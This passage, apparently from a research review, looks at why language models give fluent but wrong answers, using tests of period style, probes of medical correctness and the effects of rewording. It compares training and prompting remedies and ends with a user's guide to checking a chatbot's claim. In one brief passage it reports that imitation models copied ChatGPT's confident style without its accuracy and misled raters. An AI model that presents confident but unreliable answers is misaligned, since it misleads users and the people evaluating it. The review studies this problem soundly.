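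Two English scholars also tried to tell ten paragraphs generated by TimeCapsule from ten real ones. One recognised every generated paragraph, while the other mistook 40% of them for real. Between them, they wrongly rejected 45% of the real paragraphs. One rejected a passage by Dickens because "brick-and-mortar" sounded like a phrase from the 1990s.

The same scholar accepted a generated passage about parish life as "Boring as hell so most likely authentic Victorian". The passage credits a treatise on farming to a Dr D'Arblay, but the scholars were judging only who wrote the passage, not whether the treatise existed. Two readers are too few to estimate how often experts make such mistakes, but their comments show how a reader can take a dull, familiar style as a sign that a text is genuine.

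### Scoring style and substance separately

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates fluent answers from reliable ones. It has 866 questions, each specifying a context, based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. For example, one question asks for an answer from an 1897 American encyclopedia about the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain. The correct answer is Duke of Anjou.

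To score style, a classifier estimates when each answer was written. Because the classifier also misdates real texts, Underwood and colleagues rank each answer's error among those for genuine passages of similar date and length. If a model wrote exactly like people of the period, its ranks would be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is

date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

where W is how far the model's ranks are from an even spread, and W₀ is how far a sample of genuine passages of the same size would typically be. A score of 100 means that the classifier finds the model's dating errors no stranger than those for real texts.

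A Claude model scores substance by comparing each answer with one from a historical text, without being told which is which. An answer to one of the 520 simpler questions passes if Claude judges it at least as good as the historical one. For the other 346, which include all the writing tasks, Claude compares the answer with several right and wrong ones and gives partial credit. Underwood and colleagues set this scale so that a typical historical answer scores 90.

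The table shows the results for seven of the models when they wrote their own answers.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing tasks | Date fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 99.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.4 | 66.6 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.2 | 60.9 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period prose | 62.7 | 53.8 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
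| Talkie, instruction-tuned | 22.6 | 32.9 | 87.7 |

The strongest recent models mostly do well on both style and knowledge. Across all 12 models tested, the correlation between knowledge and date fidelity is about 0.55, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But a good style score doesn't guarantee that a particular model has a good knowledge score. Talkie sounds far more like the period than GPT-4o does, but its knowledge score is about a third of GPT-4o's.

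Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period prose raised its date fidelity by 33 points and improved its writing more than superficially. Its knowledge score fell by six points, which could be chance, but its score for filling gaps in historical passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

Talkie's low knowledge score partly reflects trouble with writing answers. Its base version scored only 20.3 on knowledge questions when it had to write the answers. When Underwood and colleagues instead checked which of several fixed answers each open model gave the highest probability, Talkie's base version was correct on 44.0% of the questions, the best result of the seven models they tested this way.

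This method causes a different problem for modern models. On writing tasks, where the answers are long, Qwen2.5 72B gave the historical answer the highest probability only 8.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Underwood and colleagues explain that style can determine which long answer is most probable, much as wording affected scores on HellaSwag.

Style and substance also overlap. An 1888 medical textbook says "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a modern model writes that the heart's contraction and relaxation is the "primary driver" of blood flow. Underwood and colleagues point out that "real cause" implies a single cause, which "primary driver" avoids. The substance scores also depend on Claude's judgement, though in a check on 90 pairs of answers, the scoring agreed with human readers 68.9% of the time, about as often as the readers agreed with each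 other (66.7%).

### Looking inside the model

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that an answer is wrong. Mishra and colleagues paired each of their reworded questions with a right or wrong answer and asked four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3) whether the answer was medically correct. They recorded each model's activity before it replied and used a linear probe to predict from that activity whether the answer was right.

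They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the four models for 100 questions whose facts were not in the probes' training data.

| Style of the test question | Probe trained on textbook style | Probe trained on all four styles |
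|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.763 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.767 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.725 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.663 |

The probe trained on textbook-style text still worked in the other styles, but less well. A more lenient test gave higher scores of 0.755 for patient wording, 0.723 for colloquial wording and 0.704 for clinical notes. Those scores overstate the probe's robustness because most of the reworded questions were about facts it had already trained on in textbook style.

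Training the probe on all four styles improved its results on the three unfamiliar ones and slightly worsened them on textbook questions. Mixing styles may not explain the improvement, because a probe trained only on patient wording had almost the same average over the four styles (0.728, against 0.729 for the mixed probe).

Changing the exam lowered the textbook probe's score more than changing the style did. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the probe scored about 0.56, barely better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of these questions to look like MedQA's made no difference. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam's wrong answers were written. On 84 questions that people had posted on Reddit, the probe scored 0.695 for Qwen and 0.680 for Llama, but 0.606 and 0.542 for the two Gemma models.

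They also tested whether measures of a model's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's certainty about each token it wrote was almost useless for this, scoring 0.46 for Llama. Agreement between repeated answers was more useful. The best signal was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct, which scored 0.67 to 0.77 and matched or nearly matched the probe on the two larger models. This probability is internal to the model, so the result doesn't show whether a written claim such as "I am 95% sure" is trustworthy.

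A probe's score also can't be read as the probability that an answer is right. The average gap between the scores and the actual share of correct answers was 0.34, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. With a gap that large, answers scored around 0.90 might be right only 56% of the time. A standard correction reduced the gap to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues warn that probes of this accuracy aren't good enough to protect patients. A probe can also fail when the conversation changes, as Lampinen and colleagues found after role-play.

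### Rewording the question

A change of voice can alter a model's answer to the same medical case. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a Gemini model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways. The first version reads like a doctor's summary. In the second, patients describe their illness alongside worries about money and work. In the third, they describe it in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. An automated check confirmed that each version kept the original facts.

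Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered 63.5% of the questions correctly from the doctor's version, 54.6% from the patient's version about money and work, and 53.1% from the patient's version about family and tradition. Every model did worse with both patient versions than with the doctor's, and the larger models showed no clear advantage.

In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", while the doctor's version reads "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease when given the doctor's version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's version.

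The patient versions differ in more than voice. They are over twice as long, most add some medically relevant detail, and the Gemini model wrote them with settings that produce more varied text. In 84 cases, Gemini also added the original text word for word at the end of the version about money and work. The models therefore had all the original facts in those cases, but accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the doctor's version. Singh and colleagues don't attribute the drop to voice alone, because the extra detail and different settings could also have contributed.

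The gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points when a model first rewrote the patient's account as a doctor's summary and then answered from the summary. Since the same model did the rewriting, it probably had the medical knowledge but failed to apply it to the patient's words. However, the summaries sometimes contained invented details.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatments. When they asked the same question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion about the evidence 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive ("Does it work?") and the other negative ("Does it not work?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. The drop did not differ significantly between questions in technical language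 and questions in plain language.

These figures measure consistency, so two answers that agree could both be wrong. Almost a quarter of the answers differed even when the question was identical, so an answer that changes after rewording is weak evidence that the wording caused the change.

Rewording made much less difference in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), where models answered questions about patient records. Most models had nearly the same accuracy with either of two phrasings. The wording may have mattered less because finding a fact in a record is probably easier than weighing the results of several trials.

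### Testing one answer

Suppose a chatbot says that long-term metformin use can lower vitamin B12. Someone who can't inspect the model can still test the answer in three steps:

1. Ask the question again in the same words, and then in a different style, such as "been on metformin for years, could I be low in anything?" Use a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. If the vitamin changes, the answer needs more checking, although the change may be random. If it stays the same, it may still be wrong. A model that learned the supplement seller's claim could say "vitamin C" every time.

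2. Ask for the fact in another form, such as "Which diabetes drugs can lower vitamin B12?" This can reveal whether the first answer depended on one familiar phrase. But a model may fail a reversed question even when it has learned the fact, and it may pass by repeating the same false source. Avoid "Metformin lowers B12, doesn't it?", which gives away the answer and invites the model to agree.

3. Find a source independently, such as the official leaflet for the drug, and read what it says. A citation from the chatbot isn't enough, because the cited page may not support the claim. Yun and colleagues cite work by Wu and others from 2025 in which a version of GPT-4 that retrieved sources fully supported its answers to only 30% of the public's questions. Newer systems may do better, but the reader still has to open the page. The leaflet itself may be out of date, and it can only describe what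 happens to patients in general. Finding out whether a particular patient is low in B12 takes a blood test.

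## What reduces the mismatch, and what does each remedy leave unsolved?

Developers can rewrite training text as questions and answers, tune a model on example answers, or train it on new documents. Users can add worked examples or a source to the prompt. Most of these remedies help a model state facts that are already in its training text or prompt. They do much less to correct errors in that text, and training on new documents often makes a model worse at other tasks.

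### Rewriting text before pretraining

Most specialist prose doesn't answer questions, but a language model can rewrite it so that it does. Rewriting web text on a large scale goes back to WRAP, a 2024 method by Maini and others. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two kinds of rewriting that WRAP inspired, one into clear prose like Wikipedia's and one into conversational questions and answers. The developer prompts an instruction-tuned model to rewrite a web page in a chosen style, then adds the result to the corpus. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote Portuguese documents in four styles, producing about 30 billion tokens from every 10 billion.

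Rewriting training pages mainly helps with facts that a model has learned but doesn't give when asked. Several versions of a page provide the variety that helped models answer questions about invented people, and a question-and-answer version also matches the form of users' questions. But a faithful rewrite adds no facts and keeps the page's mistakes.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared styles of rewriting under the same conditions. They had Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, rewrite web pages that a filter had chosen for educational value. For each style, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. The table gives average scores across 12 benchmarks and individual scores for four of them. SQuAD consists of questions about a passage in the prompt.

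| Training text | Average | MMLU | SQuAD | PIQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages only | 11.8 | 12.2 | 34.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| With Wikipedia-style prose | 13.1 | 13.5 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 | 14.1 | 45.5 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| With FAQs | 14.5 | 14.2 | 50.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| With tables and a question | 14.8 | 14.7 | 47.4 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| With mathematical word problems | 15.3 | 14.4 | 53.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
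| DCLM, a different web corpus | 13.8 | 12.8 | 42.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 |

These can't be plain accuracies, because guessing would score 25% on HellaSwag, so they are useful only for comparing the models with one another.

This experiment comes closer to isolating genre than comparisons of different web pages, because all the rewritten versions started from the same source. FAQs and tutorials helped more than Wikipedia-style prose, but the largest gains were on SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find an answer in a given text. The gain on MMLU, which tests what a model can answer from memory, was only about two points. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that merely resembles the benchmarks.

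They also describe a trade-off in which rewritten text improves knowledge and reading but weakens common sense. Every rewritten mixture did score lower than DCLM on PIQA and HellaSwag, but the original educational pages scored just as low, so most of that gap seems to come from the choice of pages rather than the rewriting. Rewriting itself lowered these scores when it replaced the original text completely. With FAQs alone, for example, the HellaSwag score was 6.6, compared with 7.7 for the mixture.

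The overall gain is unlikely to be luck. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the comparison between original pages and a mixture with tables in 72 training runs, varying the random starting point or the order of the text. The mixture scored about five points higher at every model size, while scores for the same setup usually varied by less than half a point.

### Errors from the rewriting model

A rewriting model can introduce mistakes that the original page didn't contain. Niklaus and colleagues checked the equations in 10,000 mathematical word problems from each of six small models. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right and SmolLM2 got 57.3%. Although the prompt asked for mathematics, 23% of SmolLM2's texts contained no digits.

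Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored highest, averaging 16.6 over four formats, compared with 14.5 for models trained on Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SmolLM2's rewrites, since 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 texts opened with the same word, "Problem". They then used SmolLM2 to produce FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion rewritten tokens.

The benchmarks evidently didn't penalise the bad arithmetic much, so a good score doesn't show that rewritten text is accurate. The check also covered only equations, so it would miss an error such as "vitamin B12" changed to "vitamin B6" in an FAQ about metformin. A model trained on that FAQ might then repeat the error. If the developer asked for several versions of the page and the same mistake appeared in each, the variety would make the false fact easier to recall, just as it does with true ones.

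Developers can prompt a model to rewrite text faithfully or train it to do so. *KItCAT* (2026) prompts its rewriting model to keep every detail and not to add, alter or remove any fact, but a prompt doesn't guarantee this. *RePro* (2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter rewriting model with rewards for staying faithful to the original.

*RePro* also raises a problem with measuring the benefit of rewriting. It compares its method with question-and-answer pairs from a larger model that had no such constraint. The pairs helped with reading and world knowledge, but *RePro* suggests that much of the gain came from the larger model's own knowledge. If so, rewriting can supply missing facts after all, but nobody can trace them to the page they appear to come from.

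Findings differ somewhat on how capable a rewriting model must be. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from using models larger than 1 billion parameters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a Llama model of that size produced no useful data, while a stronger model did. Those experiments continued training existing models on a small collection of texts, so accurate details may have mattered more than in a broad web corpus.

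Current reports suggest that developers now routinely train on synthetic text without routinely checking it. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic text, including text written to cover chosen topics, among the ingredients of an 8.2-trillion-token corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes putting diversity first, grounding synthetic data in real data, and doing no verification in many pipelines.

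A stronger model can also judge text during pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) split documents into 128-token pieces. For each piece, a judge model compares possible continuations, which can include the original, a rewritten version, and the new model's own attempts. The new model learns to favour the continuations the judge rates higher. In continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this improved factuality by 36.2% relative to ordinary training, but a relative gain doesn't show how many statements were still false. The judge's instructions on factuality also tell it to assume that the original human text is accurate, so if the original were the supplement seller's page, it would mark "vitamin B12" as an error.

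### Labelling text with its source

Source labels could help with false text in two ways. If a label comes before a document, the model can use it to predict every word that follows. It can then learn that "metformin can lower vitamin" continues with "B12" on pages labelled as drug leaflets and with "C" on pages labelled as coming from a supplement shop. A prompt that begins with the leaflet label should make the right answer more likely. If the label comes after the document, the model is trained to predict the source of the preceding text, which is closer to citing.

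There is less evidence for the first use. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gao and others in which short source hints before a document could steer a model's behaviour but did not teach it to cite. Even if a model is steered towards a trustworthy kind of source, that source may still be wrong.

Huang and colleagues studied the second use. They improved their models' citations with two kinds of synthetic exercise. In one, the question is about the contents of a named document, which trains the model to recall facts from a given source. In the other, the answer combines passages from several documents and gives the title for each claim, so the model learns to recall where a fact came from.

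The test used invented documents that the model, Qwen-2.5-7B, could not have seen before. Without training on these documents, the model named the right one in 0.9% of its citations. Training with titles at the end raised this to 2.4%, and the exercises raised it to 24.4%. The share of correct answers was 24.2% without training, 24.8% with the titles and 31.9% with the exercises. The exercises probably improved the answers because they also restated the facts in new forms.

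A separate comparison on the same kind of documents measured how often the model's first choice of title was correct. "Repeated passes" means more training on the same documents with their titles.

| Training | Given the whole document | Given a question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Title at the end, repeated passes | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| With exercises | 95.2% | 54.2% |

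Repetition taught the model which title goes with which document, but it didn't help the model cite that document for an answer. The same gap exists between reciting a biography and answering a question about it. The exercises narrowed the gap, but in the main experiment they used about seven times as many synthetic tokens as the original documents contained.

A correct citation shows where a claim probably came from, so a reader can check it. The claim can still be false, because the model may accurately cite an unreliable source, such as a supplement seller.

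### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning mostly helps when a model has learned a fact but doesn't produce it in answer to a question. For example, Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, answered far more questions about historical events correctly after instruction tuning.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) showed the limits of training on another model's answers. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies, and human raters at first found the results competitive with ChatGPT. But more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the copied replies. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style much better than its accuracy.

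Despite that result, a model may still be able to learn facts from a stronger one. The question-and-answer pairs in *RePro* apparently passed on some of the larger model's knowledge, perhaps because pretraining uses far more text, much of which states facts. Copying from stronger models is also now common. *K2-Horizon* reports better performance after using two newly released models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write tasks and worked solutions for its fine-tuning. The older warning still applies to evaluation, because raters who see only a well-written reply may not notice that it is wrong.

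In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers it could already produce. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar ones, it became more likely to give false answers to other questions. One interpretation is that unfamiliar examples teach a model to answer whether or not it has learned the fact.

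This suggests that instruction tuning works best with questions whose answers the model has already learned. For example, a developer could add the question about metformin to the tuning set only after checking that the base model completes "Long-term metformin use can lower vitamin" with "B12". New facts would come from another source.

More recent studies found that training a model on new documents damaged its other abilities. They didn't measure whether the model gave false answers to questions it could previously answer, so they neither confirm nor overturn Gekhman and colleagues' result.

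### Turning new documents into exercises

A hospital might want a model to answer questions about the hospital's guidelines without looking them up. Question-and-answer training covers only the facts someone asks about, while continued pretraining covers whole documents but gives little practice in answering. AdaptLLM combined the two by placing exercises after each document. *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages.

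1. In the first stage, the model learns to reproduce documents in response to instructions. It may have to continue a document from its opening, rebuild it from a summary or outline, or write it out after a short instruction to read it. Only the document text counts towards the loss.

2. In the second stage, it trains on questions about the documents, and only the answers count.

3. The third stage blends the trained model with the original instruction-tuned one to recover abilities that the first two stages damaged. In the simplest version,

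new parameters = original + λ × (trained − original)

With λ = 0.5, for example, every parameter moves halfway. Kou and colleagues tried 12 ways of blending and chose one using questions set aside for that purpose.

They tested the method on two text collections. The table shows results for one of them, Common Corpus, with 14,258 training questions and 750 test questions. IFEval tests whether a reply follows explicit instructions. All figures are percentages.

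| Model | Training | Questions about the documents | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 11.2 | 77.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Questions only | 35.5 | 54.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Continued pretraining, then questions | 38.3 | 26.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Three stages | 36.5 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 34.3 | 84.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Questions only | 42.4 | 51.1 | 8.8 |
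| Qwen3-4B | Continued pretraining, then questions | 49.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Three stages | 50.5 | 59.8 | 19.5 |

All three kinds of training helped the models answer questions about the documents but made them worse at following instructions. Continued pretraining did less damage than its rows show, because those models started from base versions without the original instruction tuning.

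The MMLU scores also need careful interpretation, because they could greatly overstate the loss of knowledge. Guessing would score 25%, so forgetting alone can't explain a score of 8.8%. Kou and colleagues allowed ten tokens for each answer, and a model that had just learned to answer in sentences may not have reached the letter within that limit. This would be a failure of form, like the shortened answers in *InstructReplay*.

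Much of the gain may also come from extra training. Kou and colleagues trained models on questions alone for as many tokens as the first two stages used. Llama reached 40.4%, higher than with the three stages, and Qwen reached 46.8%. The three-stage models still had better average scores on general tests.

Larger models recovered more. Qwen3-32B went from 47.2% to 62.8% on the document questions, and its MMLU score ended at 74.5%, close to the original 74.8%. Its IFEval score stayed 20 points below its original level. The model still got more than a third of the document questions wrong, even though Kou and colleagues counted partly correct answers as correct. Language models graded the answers, and the first two graders gave exactly the same score only 71% of the time.

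The best order of training remains unclear. Jiang and colleagues got their best results when they trained models on questions before the test documents, while Kou and colleagues put the documents first. The two groups used different documents, models and tests, so we can't tell from their scores which order is better.

### Distilling a document into a model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) use the same model in both roles, but only the teacher has the document in its prompt. The student must learn to give the teacher's answers without the document.

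Training compares their probabilities for each next token. If t(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and s(a) is the student's, there are two common measures of the difference:

forward = Σ_a t(a) log [t(a) / s(a)]

reverse = Σ_a s(a) log [s(a) / t(a)]

The choice matters most for facts that the student lacks. Suppose the teacher has read a metformin leaflet and gives "B12" a probability of 0.9 and "D" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999. (These numbers are invented.) In the forward measure, the push to raise "B12" is t(a) − s(a), or about 0.9. In the reverse measure, it is

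s(a) × [reverse − log (s(a) / t(a))] ≈ 0.001 × (2.29 + 6.80) ≈ 0.009

The forward measure's push is about 99 times as strong. The reverse measure multiplies everything by the student's probability, so it has very little effect on an answer to which the student assigns a low probability.

Training on the student's own output causes a second problem. If the right answer is the code ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of its attempt doesn't train it to continue from A. The student has to learn the first letter before it can train on the second, so the problem is worst for long, unfamiliar answers. Cho and colleagues confirmed both problems with lists of random codes, which no model could have learned beforehand.

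Their method measures the forward difference at each token. As the difference grows, the teacher has more influence over which token comes next, and training relies more on the forward measure. The student mostly determines the next token when the difference is small. They trained a separate copy of each model on each of 20 biomedical articles, then asked roughly 100 new questions per article, all written by GPT-5.4. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer exactly matched the reference answer or a listed synonym.

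| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no article | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Distillation on the student's own output, reverse measure | 31.7 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 41.2 | 31.0 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | 46.9 | 37.6 |
| No training, article in the prompt | 73.3 | 67.8 |

The new method was the best way of training the article into the model, but it closed the gap between having no article and having it in the prompt by only a little over half for Llama and less than half for Qwen. It also needed roughly 600 to 1,300 training questions for each article.

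The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain on questions that people wrote. Cho and colleagues had 62 such questions about a second set of documents, 20 papers on language processing. Llama scored 0.453 with the new method and 0.471 with ordinary fine-tuning, on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the reference answer. With so few questions, that difference could easily be due to chance.

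Every method damaged other abilities, especially in Llama. Llama's average over six general tests fell from 0.517 to 0.424 after training on a biomedical article with the new method, and to 0.440 with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen started at 0.691 and stayed above 0.65 with every method. Some of the other methods also produced models that gave the same answer to almost every question, including one that answered "yes" to 105 of 106, the worst case.

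### Worked examples in the prompt

A user can put a few questions with good answers before the real question, without changing the model. These examples make an answer a more likely continuation, as the "Q:" and "A:" layout did in the invented metformin corpus, and show how long and technical the answer should be. This is most useful for base models.

The effect of examples depends on the model. They helped both of Acharya and colleagues' specialist models with college chemistry but did not help GPT-2 XL, and they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B much worse at mathematics.

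Examples can also teach a model the form of an answer without its substance. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 three examples of answers with citations, then asked it about scientific papers. Its answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper. The accuracy score is a little suspect because GPT-4.1 also graded the answers. The citation score may be slightly harsh because another paper could have supported the same claim, and because the researchers could not restrict GPT-4.1 to a list of real titles as they did with their own models.

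### Retrieving a source

With retrieval, a search system looks for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This helps most when the model never learned a fact, but it can also help when the model learned the fact and can't recall it. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) had models look up passages from the kind of text used for pretraining, and concluded that pretraining leaves some of that text's knowledge unused.

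The same paper found that a larger collection didn't make the search much less accurate. The researchers tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers mostly appear in Wikipedia. Accuracy stayed close to its earlier level after they added ordinary web text to a collection of Wikipedia and pages known to be relevant. A question about a rare drug interaction, by contrast, may have only one good source among many pages that discuss the same drug.

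Models still make errors when the right source is in the prompt. In Cho and colleagues' biomedical test, which supplied the article, Llama's first answer failed to match the reference answer on 26.7% of questions and Qwen's on 32.2%. When the models could offer up to five answers, about 23–24% of questions still had no match. Some of the unmatched answers were probably correct but worded differently. The test involved no search, so a real system would also make mistakes in finding the article.

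A rough calculation shows how good the search would have to be. If it finds the right article a share r of the time, and a wrong article does no harm, Llama's accuracy would be

r × 73.3% + (1 − r) × 12.1%

With r = 0.8, this gives about 61%. Retrieval would match the best trained version of Llama, at 46.9%, when r is about 0.57. This assumes that a wrong article does no harm, which is generous because the model may answer from it.

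Huang and colleagues compared citations from memory with citations from retrieved documents while varying the quality of the search. Retrieval did better than memory when the search was good but worse when it was poor, and combining the two generally worked best. Their retrieval method also needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question as answering from memory.

Retrieval can correct a model that has learned a false claim if the search finds a better source. If it finds a supplement seller's page instead, the model may repeat the page's claim about vitamin C and cite it. A hospital can reduce this risk by limiting the search to current drug leaflets and its own guidelines, but someone has to choose those sources and keep them up to date.

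### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Best evidence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting pretraining text | Learned facts that don't come out as answers | Niklaus and colleagues raised an average score from 11.8 to 14.5 with FAQs | Old errors survive, and the rewriting model can add new ones |
| Source labels | Imitation of false text, by making claims easier to check | Huang and colleagues raised correct citations of new documents from 2.4% to 24.4% by adding exercises | Most citations were still wrong, and a cited page may be false |
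| Instruction tuning | Learned facts that don't come out as answers | Luo and colleagues found 34.5% correct answers from tuned Talkie and 2.9% from its base model | Style can improve without accuracy, and unfamiliar answers may encourage false ones |
| Documents, then questions, then blending | Facts never learned | Kou and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's score on document questions from 47.2% to 62.8% | Over a third of answers were wrong, and instruction-following got worse |
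| Distillation | Facts never learned | Cho and colleagues raised Llama's exact matches from 12.1% to 46.9% | Each copy learned one article and lost some general ability |
| Worked examples | Learned facts that don't come out as answers | Acharya and colleagues saw a specialist model rise from 26% to 35% on college chemistry | Examples rarely supply the missing fact, and they made one model worse |
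| Retrieval | Facts never learned, and false claims if the source is better | Cho and colleagues found 73.3% exact matches with the right article in the prompt | About a quarter of answers didn't match, before counting search errors |
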